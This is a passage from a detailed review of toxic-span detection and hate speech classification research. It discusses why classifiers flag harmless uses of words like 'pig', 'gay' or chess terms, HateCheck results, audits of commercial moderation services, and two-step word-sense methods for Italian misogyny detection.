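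Training for classification also doesn't require a model to find every toxic word. Li and colleagues trained one version of their model with an extra penalty that pushed it to rely on the toxic words, and another without it. The two classified comments almost equally well, with F1 scores of 80.9 with the penalty and 80.6 without it. At finding toxic spans, they scored 77.9 with the penalty and 65.2 without it. A span counted as found if the model marked more than half of it.

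The type of label may also have contributed to the difference between BERT and the LSTM, because Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained the LSTM to predict what share of raters had found a comment toxic. A model can also improve at both classifying comments and locating toxic words. When they added 80,000 comments to the LSTM's training data, its AUC rose to 94.2 and its F1 for toxic words rose to 58.8. That F1 almost equalled the 58.9 of an LSTM trained on marked spans, though SpanBERT trained on spans still scored highest, at 63.0.

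### Moving to a new domain

Taggers lose much of their advantage on text from a different source than their training data. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) trained programs on either the news comments from the 2021 competition or the HateXplain posts from Twitter and Gab, then tested them on both. The F1 scores below are for toxic texts only.

| Method | News: trained on news | News: trained on HateXplain | HateXplain: trained on HateXplain | HateXplain: trained on news |
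|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 64.4 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 34.2 |
| Lexicon built from training spans | 59.8 | 13.6 | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| Best published lexicon | 46.1 | 46.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

On average, lexicons built from the training spans kept 34% of their score in the new domain, taggers kept 50%, and extraction methods kept 62%. The published lexicons didn't change, because they contained nothing learned from either collection, and they scored best in both directions.

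Picking the best of four published lexicons after seeing the results slightly favours the lexicon method. This doesn't matter on the news comments, because all four beat the BERT tagger trained on HateXplain, but on HateXplain only two of them beat the tagger trained on news.

The drop also overstates how badly the taggers generalize. The two groups of annotators had different instructions, so a tagger that had learned to reproduce one group's labels perfectly would still lose points on the other's. Schouten and colleagues judged the labels doubtful in 40.9% of the HateXplain errors they examined and in 23.5% of the news errors.

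The drop was much smaller in *MUTEX*, where the same instructions applied to all the text. A tagger trained only on Urdu news scored 52.4 on social media, compared with 57.6 for one trained on all the sources. A tagger trained on social media scored 53.8 on news, compared with 62.3 for the one trained on all the sources.

Some of the tagger's errors in the new domain involved explicitly toxic words, which appeared in 21% of its missed spans on HateXplain and 32% on the news comments. The tagger also sometimes marked the group under attack as part of the insult. Schouten and colleagues have a separate category for partly missed phrases, such as when a program marks only "jerk" in "diesel jerk", but their summary combines it with other kinds of missed text. The published lexicons avoided many of the misses of explicit words, but they don't distinguish "diesel" in an insult from its ordinary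 use.

### What stays toxic after rewriting

If the marked words carried all of a comment's toxicity, rewriting them should make the comment civil. In the 2022 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this with 2,778 toxic comments and polite versions written by crowd workers. Their SpanBERT tagger marked at least one toxic span in 1,354 of the originals. In all but 6 of these comments, the crowd workers had changed every marked span. In one exception, "he's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which is milder but keeps the marked word.

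The tagger then marked toxic spans in 93 of the polite versions. Some were still rude, as when "how freaking narcissistic do you have to be?" lost only "freaking". In others, the tagger was probably wrong. One crowd worker had changed "most of the information is total garbage" to "totally useless", and the tagger marked "useless", although it describes the information, not a person.

The other 1,424 originals had no marked span, but a separate toxicity classifier still gave them an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the comments with marked spans. Rewriting the marked words would therefore have left roughly half of the toxic comments unchanged. Some of these were presumably implicitly toxic, and others probably contained toxic words that the tagger missed. The study doesn't include a count of each.

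Programs that rewrite comments automatically had a related problem. One changed every marked span in 62.0% of the ToxicSpans comments that had any, but only 54.7% both had every span changed and passed as non-toxic. When a comment failed despite these changes, either the new words were toxic too or the toxicity was elsewhere in the comment. A second program reached 96.9% and 92.0% on the same measures, but it often invented content and kept little of the original meaning.

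### Span taggers since 2025

In 2025, Atil and colleagues found that a fine-tuned SpanBERT tagger still marked toxic spans better than the general-purpose language models they tested.

*MUTEX* gives the clearest recent evidence about incomplete phrases. Its makers examined 500 randomly sampled predictions and sorted the errors:

- 34% had the wrong boundaries, as when the tagger marked only "stupid" in "extremely stupid person"
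- 28% depended on context, such as the sarcastic "Great job ruining everything"
- 18% involved phrases that mixed Urdu and English
- 12% were implicit or culturally specific insults
- 8% were missed spans in posts with more than one

Unlike Rusert's program, this tagger was trained on marked spans, so extraction methods are not the only ones that produce incomplete phrases. The percentages don't show which type of program handles phrases better, because the Urdu annotators often included harmless nouns such as "person" in a span, which gave the tagger more opportunities to leave something out.

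Li and colleagues tried to improve extraction for Chinese, where models usually process one character at a time and extraction methods tend to mark scattered characters. They first trained a classifier on whole comments, and looked for unbroken runs of influential characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the boundaries of these runs. They then trained the classifier further, with a penalty whenever a toxic character didn't influence the result clearly more than a harmless one:

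penalty = max(0, gⱼ − gᵢ + m)

Here gᵢ and gⱼ measure how sensitive the result is to a toxic character i and a harmless character j, and m is the required margin. The complete method raised character-based F1 from 55.2 to 77.6, close to Gemini's 79.7.

When Li and colleagues left out Gemini's corrections, recall fell from 86.4 to 65.6 while precision rose from 71.0 to 79.7. The classifier could identify the most obviously toxic expressions from whole-comment labels alone, but it needed Gemini's corrections to find many of the less obvious ones. Rusert's program was similarly limited, finding "pathetic" but missing "troll".

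*ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, shows that marking hateful spans is much harder when the hate is implicit. A fine-tuned Llama 3 language model scored 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate. In 80% of its failures on implicit hate, it marked nothing, and in another 12% it marked the wrong words, typically a name or an emotionally charged word. Better span boundaries would not help with most of these tweets, because the model had usually failed to detect the hate.

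## Why do trained classifiers flag harmless uses of the same words?

A post-level classifier built on a language model takes in the whole comment, so it could learn to tell an insult from a remark about farm animals. Many classifiers still rely heavily on single words because this causes few errors on their training data. It causes more errors later, when people use the words differently.

### How training favours a shortcut

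Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 comments in a training set contain "pig", and that the word insults someone in 90 of them. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors on these comments. It could end up treating the word in several ways:

| How the classifier treats "pig" | Insults missed | Harmless uses flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and calls the comment harmless | 90 | 0 | 90 |
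| Calls every comment with the word toxic | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Uses the rest of the sentence correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier removes 80 errors by learning that "pig" signals toxicity, but only 10 more, or 0.1% of the training set, by learning to tell animals from insults. It has just ten harmless examples to learn that distinction from, and it can also get them right by memorizing an accidental detail of each, which won't help with new comments.

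On a farming forum, 990 of every 1,000 comments containing "pig" might be about animals. A classifier that had learned to treat the word as toxic wherever it appears would wrongly flag all 990, just as a word list would. More harmless examples in its training data could have prevented this.

Trained classifiers give each comment a score, and a word with toxic associations raises that score by some amount. A harmless comment may therefore cross the threshold for being flagged only when it contains several such words.

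### Words for groups of people

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, which implies that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. By the same calculation, the share was about a fifth for "muslim" and 11% for "black", which is close to the rate for all comments.

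This type of classifier can use context, but Dixon and colleagues explain that its training data contained too few harmless uses of these words to make it do so. The problem was worse for short comments, because toxic comments tend to be shorter than harmless ones.

The labels in such data may all be correct. People who abuse gay people often use the word "gay", so researchers who collect abuse also collect the word. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched the HateXplain posts for neutral words that name marginalized groups. Annotators had applied the hate speech label to 85% of the posts that contained one.

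### Suspects, software and chess

The association can also depend on a neighbouring word. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, trained a classifier that scores every word and uses the highest score for the whole comment. It wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man", with "brown" as the most toxic word. The researchers then replaced "suspect" with other nouns:

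| Noun in place of "suspect" | Toxicity score of "brown" |
|---|---|
| "mom" | 0.141 |
| "girl" | 0.334 |
| "suspect" (original) | 0.527 |
| "prisoner" | 0.717 |
| "scammer" | 0.972 |

Unlike a word list, the classifier changes its score for "brown" with the context, but it does so using another association, between a skin colour and words for criminals. Deleting "never" from the original sentence raised the score to 0.762, so the negation had not caused the error. Only this one sentence was examined, by hand, so the result can't show how common such errors are. The same classifier also gave 0.979 to the last two letters of the misspelling "magnificient", perhaps because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end the same way.

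Programmers "kill" a process and complain that a server has "died". *ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that general toxicity detectors perform poorly on software discussions because "kill", "die" and "dead" have different meanings there. The researchers therefore trained on the field's own language, using 19,651 comments in which programmers review each other's code. About 81% of the comments were harmless, and the best span tagger reached an F1 of 0.88 on toxic words.

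Chess players have a similar problem because they talk about White and Black attacking, threatening and capturing each other. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of black against white had caused the block. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested the idea by running two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. They then read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged and judged 82.4% harmless and 11.9% hateful. They could not decide about the rest. One harmless example begins "White's attack on Black is brutal."

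The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of chess comments that were flagged. One classifier, trained on general Twitter data, flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the other, trained on a white supremacist forum, flagged 0.43%. In samples of 100 flags from each, 87 of the first classifier's flags and 82 of the second's were wrong, so the two wrongly flagged about 1.1% and 0.35% of all the comments. Hate is so rare in chess discussions that even these low error rates make most flags wrong.

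Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" triggered the flags, but they didn't test this by replacing the words. They do show that the words appear near different words in chess comments than in comments on news videos. A program that completes analogies based on which words usually appear near each other completed "black is to slave as white is to ..." with "slavemaster" when trained on comments about CNN and Fox News videos, and with "slave" when trained on the chess comments.

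### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Learned associations also help explain why classifiers over-flag African American English and reclaimed slurs. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify than chess terms because whether a slur is toxic can depend on who wrote it.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with these annotators, and all performed worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The annotators assumed that each post's writer belonged to the community, which a moderation program usually can't determine.

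### How HateCheck tests for reading context

Ordinary test data can hide a classifier's reliance on single words, because the test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments. HateCheck avoids this by pairing hateful sentences with harmless ones, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing the hateful sentences as little as possible. For example, they changed "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

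The researchers chose 29 types of sentence, 18 hateful and 11 harmless, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. They created most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked every sentence, and 3,728 remained after the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.

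In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested two BERT classifiers trained on different sets of tweets and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the BERT classifiers and for Perspective:

| Hateful type / harmless contrast | BERT, hateful | BERT, harmless | Perspective, hateful | Perspective, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
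| Swear word in hate / "Sh\*t, I forgot my keys" | 82.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Vile people / vile cocktails | 88.6 | 87.7 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| "I hate" a group / "I love" a group | 88.6 | 21.7 | 98.6 | 54.0 |
| Slur as an attack / reclaimed slur | 60.4 | 39.5 | 66.0 | 28.4 |
| Calling a group scum / quoting this to object | 91.4 | 26.6 | 98.6 | 15.6 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" / "No [group] deserves to die" | 85.0 | 12.8 | 96.4 | 3.8 |

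The classifiers used some context to tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing, and attacks on people from complaints about cocktails. They failed when a sentence combined a group's name with hostile words but reversed the meaning elsewhere. Perspective scored 3.8% on negated hate, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have treated the hostile words as evidence of hate almost regardless of the "no".

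The training data caused at least some of these false flags. The second BERT classifier, which had the same architecture but was trained on different tweets, correctly passed 58.7% of neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims", compared with 20.6% for the first.

Scores on the harmless sentences are not enough to judge a classifier, because one that labels nearly everything harmless will score well. SiftNinja did this, getting 96.2% of the negated sentences right but recognizing only 9.0% of all hateful sentences. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct on hateful and harmless cases, corrects for this. Based on the published results, it was 69% for Perspective, 57% and 56% for the BERT classifiers, and 48% for SiftNinja.

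### What language models score on HateCheck

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave HateCheck to four current language models in September 2026 and instructed them to label each sentence "hateful" or "non-hateful". Balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the weakest of the four on quoted hate, still classified 84.4% of those cases correctly, compared with Perspective's earlier 15.6%.

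Some of the remaining false alarms involve reclaimed slurs. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Among sentences identical except for the group's name, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

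A group's name could also make a model miss hate. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, only reduced Hy4's gap to 6.7 points, and that change could be due to chance. The definition doesn't name immigrants, and Hy4 missed more hate against them with it than without it.

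All four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences, far more than the roughly three expected by chance. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that the definition doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts them as non-hateful, but they are toxic in the usual sense, so a comment moderator might well prefer the models' answers.

The high scores are strong evidence that current models read short sentences much better than the classifiers of 2020. But the scores may be somewhat inflated, because HateCheck has been public for years and its sentences could be in the models' training data. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three older language models on HateCheck and could rule out earlier exposure to the test for only one.

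HateCheck also has few cases like "troll". Only 30 of its sentences use a slur's spelling in an unrelated harmless sense, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." The two BERT classifiers and Perspective got between 63% and 70% of these right. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits sentences of this kind and reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to languages of Southeast Asia. In one of these languages, twelve language models recognized between 38% and 97% of the implicitly derogatory sentences, so good scores in English don't guarantee good scores in other languages.

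### Adding harmless examples

The most direct fix is to add harmless uses of the word to the training data. In the invented example, adding 80 comments about real pigs would give 90 insulting and 90 harmless uses. A classifier that went by the word alone would then make 90 errors whether it flagged every use or none, so learning to use the context would remove 90 errors instead of 10. But the classifier might stop treating "pig" as a warning sign without learning the context, and then miss insults it used to catch.

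Dixon and colleagues tried this with 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. For each identity word, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic uses down to the average for comments of similar length. They assumed the articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another classifier after adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

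They tested the classifiers on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, and measured how unevenly the false alarms fell on different identity words:

unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags, FPRₜ is the share among those containing the word t, and the sum runs over the identity words. Unevenness fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of text, not just the amount. The same measure for missed toxic sentences fell by 16%. On ordinary comments, the chance that the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one hardly changed, going from 96.0% to 95.9%.

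These results make a large increase in missed abuse unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. The classifier's miss rates can become more even across words while rising overall. The repair also covers only the words that developers think to include. Dixon and colleagues started from a list of 51 identity terms, which wouldn't help with "kill" in a software forum.

### Penalizing reliance on particular words

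Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training optimizes. One way is to list the problem words and add a penalty whenever they influence the score:

training loss = classification loss + α · Σ (influence of w)²

The sum runs over the listed words w in a comment, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty suits a word like "gay", because the rest of an abusive comment usually contains the evidence of abuse. It works poorly for "pig" and "troll". In "You pig!" the word is nearly all the evidence, so a classifier trained to disregard it would miss the insult.

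A more selective method is to label which occurrences of a word are toxic. Xiang and colleagues trained BERT on marked toxic spans as well as whole-comment labels, so training penalized the model for scoring "troll" high in a harmless sentence or low in an insult. Their data included 8,000 harmless comments chosen because they contained words common in toxic spans. One was "Don't take the bait of the troll. It's what they want."

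| Training labels | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole comments only | 32.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole comments and marked spans | 12.1% | 9.7% |

For every 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic comments, the marked spans prevented 205 false alarms and caused 57 more misses. If toxic comments are rare, the prevented false alarms will far outnumber the added misses. The benefit would still be smaller than the table suggests, because many of the harmless test comments were deliberately difficult. Some of the extra misses may occur because the method assumes that a toxic comment contains a toxic word. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail for sarcasm and other implicit toxicity.

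### Training on contrasting pairs

Contrasting pairs can be used to train a classifier as well as test it. If the training data pair "He is a pig" about a colleague with "It is a pig" about an animal, the word "pig" appears equally often in toxic and harmless sentences, so the classifier can learn to tell them apart only from the rest of each sentence. Adding Wikipedia text also corrects the balance of the data, but the harmless examples in these pairs closely resemble the insults.

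Röttger and colleagues suggested adding cases like those their classifiers had failed, such as negated hate, reclaimed slurs and quoted hate, to the training data. They warned that the new examples could introduce other biases. They didn't test the idea, so they didn't measure how much it would help or how much abuse would be missed. A developer who trained on HateCheck's sentences could also no longer use it as a fair test.

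Another difficulty is that small edits meant to reverse a text's meaning can leave some of its original tone. Wang and Song tested their four models on pairs of film reviews in which crowd workers had made small edits to turn a negative review positive or the reverse. The models correctly classified only 78–90% of the negative reviews turned positive, compared with 94–98% of the others. On the reviews that all four got wrong, the models' explanations often mentioned negativity or sarcasm that the edits had left behind. A hateful comment with one word changed could similarly remain hostile, and a classifier trained to call it harmless would learn to miss abuse.

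### What audits of commercial services found

Websites that buy moderation as a service can't retrain the classifier, so they need to know how often it makes each kind of error. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services between March and August 2024 with about five million queries. The table gives their results for three datasets. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit comments, HateXplain contains short explicit posts, and SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts missed.

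| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Cloud | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

Google Cloud's service missed the least hate on all three datasets, but only by flagging half or more of the harmless texts. Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts. The Civil Comments figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. Perspective also had an advantage on that dataset, because Jigsaw trained it on labels made under much the same instructions.

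Better thresholds would remove some of these errors. On ToxiGen, a fourth dataset of mostly machine-written implicit hate, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. But it scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a website could catch much more of this hate by lowering the threshold, though it would also flag more harmless texts.

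Identity words themselves caused other errors. The researchers replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. Identity words generally had a larger effect in harmless sentences, because a hateful sentence's score is already high and has little room to rise.

Two of the researchers also read samples of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses, with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. In 27% of Microsoft's false alarms, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's, the service had flagged a neutral sentence because it named a group. Learned associations also caused misses, as cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful texts. This accounted for 4–9% of the sampled misses, depending on the service. The coding involved much judgement, and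 the two researchers disagreed with the dataset's label in up to 13% of a service's sampled errors.

Audits of this kind can go out of date without warning. In their separate review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers rescored a public collection of text prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which nearly halved the number labelled toxic. Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes.

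Replacing these services with a language model doesn't automatically reduce both errors. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Both are small models, much weaker than the ones that did well on HateCheck.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about removing tweets automatically. In every language studied, classifiers would have either removed a lot of harmless content or left much of the hate online. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were profane or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Many of those would still count as toxic on a news site. But the classifiers ranked tweets well enough to prioritize them for human review.

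## Does working out the sense of the word first solve the problem?

Most classifiers go straight from a comment to a toxicity label. A program can instead decide first whether a word like "pig" is pejorative in its sentence, then use the answer to judge the whole comment. It would label "pig" differently in "It is a pig" and "He is a pig" before judging either comment. The first step, called word sense disambiguation, has worked fairly well on words that researchers chose for being ambiguous. But many toxic comments contain no such word, and a correct sense label doesn't always determine whether the comment is toxic.

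### Telling the uses of "cracker" apart

"Cracker" can mean a biscuit, but it is also an American slur for a white person. A language model such as BERT should give the two uses different contextual embeddings. Dinu, Iordache and colleagues (2021) checked this in *A Computational Exploration of Pejorative Language in Social Media*, using tweets that contained the word. They reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to two so that they could plot every use as a point. Most of the pejorative uses landed near one another, and so did most of the others, although nobody had trained this BERT model to tell them apart.

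A program can classify a new use by finding the labelled uses most similar to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The embedding of "cracker" is (0.9, 0.1) in a labelled tweet about cheese and (0.2, 0.8) in a labelled insult. In a new tweet about soup, it is (0.8, 0.3). Its similarity is 0.97 to the cheese tweet and 0.57 to the insult, so the program labels the new use harmless. Dinu and colleagues' simplest classifier worked this way, but used the four most similar tweets instead of one.

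### One classifier for each word

Dinu and colleagues started from a lexicon of 2,903 English words that Wiktionary lists as derogatory. Finding one of these words in a tweet does little to show whether the tweet is hateful or offensive. In one collection that other researchers had labelled, the listed words appeared in 78% of the hateful tweets and 44% of those that were only offensive, but also in 53% of those that were neither.

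They then built two sets of tweets from this collection, pairing each tweet with one listed word it contains. Two linguists labelled each word as pejorative or not, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers trained a separate classifier for every word and tested it on tweets held back from training. The baseline always chose the word's most common label.

| Dataset | Words | Tweet-word pairs | Baseline F1 | Best F1 | Baseline accuracy | Best accuracy |
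|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEJOR1 | 23 | 944 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| PEJOR2 | 11 | 313 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 67.3% | 82.5% |

The baseline is roughly the best that a word list could do. The embeddings removed a little under half of its errors, but the average word was still misread about one time in six. The best classifier in both cases was a small neural network on top of the embeddings. RoBERTa's embeddings gave lower scores than BERT's on both datasets with every type of classifier.

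The linguists agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, because their question was narrow. A use counted as pejorative only if it matched a sense that Wiktionary marks as derogatory. People agree much less about whether a word is hateful. In HateWiC, a dataset of about 4,000 dictionary example sentences, three annotators judged whether a word's meaning in the sentence was hateful, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.45. *Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who "attacked her napoleon", a pastry. One annotator called the word hateful, perhaps because the short sentence suggested a person. Two annotators also disagreed about "shrink" in a sentence where someone mentions advice from their psychiatrist. Even a program that identified the dictionary sense perfectly would not match some readers' judgments of such words.

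### Words without labelled examples

A classifier trained only on "cracker" can't be used for "troll". Someone has to collect and label tweets containing "troll", then train another classifier on them. PEJOR2 has about 28 labelled tweets per word. At that rate, covering all 2,903 words in the lexicon would take more than 80,000 labelled tweets, and there may not be 28 tweets to find for a rare insult.

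Dinu and colleagues tried to avoid the labelling in Spanish by having a program sort each word's embeddings into two groups. The groups matched the pejorative and harmless uses 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random sorting. A person still has to identify which group contains the insults before the method can work as a classifier. The program may have split the tweets by some other difference, such as topic, rather than by whether the word was pejorative.

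Another option is one classifier for all words. HateWiC is a good test of this because it has only about two sentences for each of its 1,888 dictionary senses, so a program can hardly learn each word separately. Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, tested small Llama 3 language models on it. The best reached an accuracy of 76%, close to the 78% of an earlier method based on BERT. Always answering "not hateful" would have scored 53%. Training the best model further on HateWiC hardly changed its score, which suggests that its earlier training had already covered most of what it needed about the words. Part of the remaining error comes from the labels, since the annotators were unanimous on only 58% of the sentences.

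A program can also get a word's meaning from a dictionary. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, did this for dog whistles, which are ordinary-looking words with a coded meaning for some readers. "Soy", for example, can mock a man as weak and effeminate. When language models had to find the coded word themselves, the best one detected that a text contained a dog whistle in 87% of cases, but identified the right word in only 76%. The researchers then gave the models the word, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. GPT-4 did best. To reduce chance errors, they repeated the question and kept only consistent answers. They collected 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and the US Congress this way.

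Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built a hate speech detector on the same principle. Its English vocabulary has 3,904 derogatory terms, each with a description of its offensive and harmless meanings. When a term appears in a text, a language model reads the description and decides which meaning fits. A separate prompt asks the model whether the text attacks a group, without using the vocabulary. The system flags the text if either check finds hate speech. These are the results for English tweets with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model:

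| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of listed terms | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Whole text, no vocabulary | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Either one | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The sense check was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed 71% of the hate speech. Adding it to the check that reads the whole text raised recall by 13 points and lowered precision by only one, so most of the extra flags were correct. The gain was smaller in French and Greek, where F1 rose by two points. With a small Llama model in English, F1 didn't change. The sense check therefore seems more useful as an addition to reading the whole text than as a replacement for it.

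### Passing the sense to a second classifier

The most direct test of the two-step idea is *PejorativITy* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024), a study of detecting misogyny in Italian tweets. Misogyny is a narrower category than toxicity. The researchers chose 24 words that have an ordinary meaning but can also insult a woman, such as "gallina" (a hen, or a stupid woman) and "balena" (a whale, or a fat woman). They collected 50 tweets for each word, 1,200 in all. After trials with six annotators, one expert labelled whether the word was pejorative and whether the tweet was misogynous.

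They trained one model on all 24 words to predict the sense. It reached a macro F1 of 0.82, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. They passed its prediction to a second model, which judged the tweet, in one of two ways:

- appending a note to the tweet, such as "balena is not pejorative"
- substituting a word with only one meaning, such as "grassa" (fat) for the insult or "cetaceo" (cetacean) for the animal

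They also tried both methods with the expert's sense labels, to see how well the second step could work if the first made no mistakes.

| Input to the misogyny classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.68 |
| With a note, predicted sense | 0.75 |
| With a substitution, predicted sense | 0.77 |
| With a note, human sense label | 0.83 |
| With a substitution, human sense label | 0.87 |

Knowing the sense clearly helped, though mistakes in the first step removed about half of the possible gain. The test set has only 96 tweets, so the two-point difference between the methods may be due to chance.

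The large gain also reflects how closely the misogyny and word-sense labels match in this dataset. Of the 397 misogynous tweets, 391 use the listed word pejoratively. A rule that labels a tweet misogynous whenever the human sense label is "pejorative" would have a macro F1 of 0.80 on the test set. Most of the improvement from 0.68 to 0.87 could therefore come from the sense label alone.

Muti and colleagues also report that false positives on these 96 tweets fell from 25 to 16 with the note and to 21 with the substitution. These counts are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. A classifier that flags 25 of the 68 harmless tweets in the test set can't have an F1 above 0.78 on the harmless class, but the published figure is 0.79. The F1 scores are averages over three training runs, while the counts may come from a single run. The F1 scores imply about 17 false positives without the sense labels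 and 15 to 18 with them. They also imply that the number of misogynous tweets the classifier missed fell from about 11 to about 5. The overall improvement is well supported, but it is unclear how much of it came from fewer false positives.

The benefit almost disappeared on two older Italian test sets of 1,000 tweets each. On the 2018 set, false positives stayed at 107 with the note and rose to 112 with the substitution. On the 2020 set, they fell from 127 to 126 with the note and to 121 with the substitution. Macro F1 changed by at most one point. The main reason is that only 34 tweets in the 2018 set and 192 in the 2020 set contained any of the 24 words. On those tweets alone, the note raised macro F1 by three points in the 2018 set and four in the 2020 set, while the substitution didn't raise it in either.

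### "Balena" in the two-step program

One tweet describes a whale shark, "squalo balena" in Italian, plunging into shoals of fish to feed its immense body. A classifier trained mostly on examples of "balena" as an insult might flag the tweet, especially because it also mentions size. The sense model labels the word neutral. The misogyny classifier then receives either the tweet with a note that "balena" is not pejorative, or a version that says "squalo cetaceo" instead. The second version is inaccurate, because a whale shark is a fish, not a cetacean, but it removes the possible insult.

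Another tweet asks whether the "balena" in the tiny shorts is also a victim of the patriarchy and can dress as she likes. Here the word insults a woman's body. The classifier that received only the tweet judged it correctly. But the sense model labelled the word neutral, and the misogyny classifier then got the tweet wrong with both methods, because the note described the insult as harmless and the substitution removed it. The rest of the tweet had been enough for the right answer, so the extra step made the result worse.

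Substitution can also go wrong when the sense label is right. "Balena" can be a form of the verb "balenare", to flash. The researchers didn't distinguish the two harmless meanings, so their program replaced every neutral "balena" with both "cetaceo" and "balenare", at least one of which was wrong. A note avoids this problem because it leaves the original words in place, which may be why only the note helped on the older test sets.

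The researchers also measured how training changed the embeddings of "balena". The table gives its average cosine similarity to one word for each meaning:

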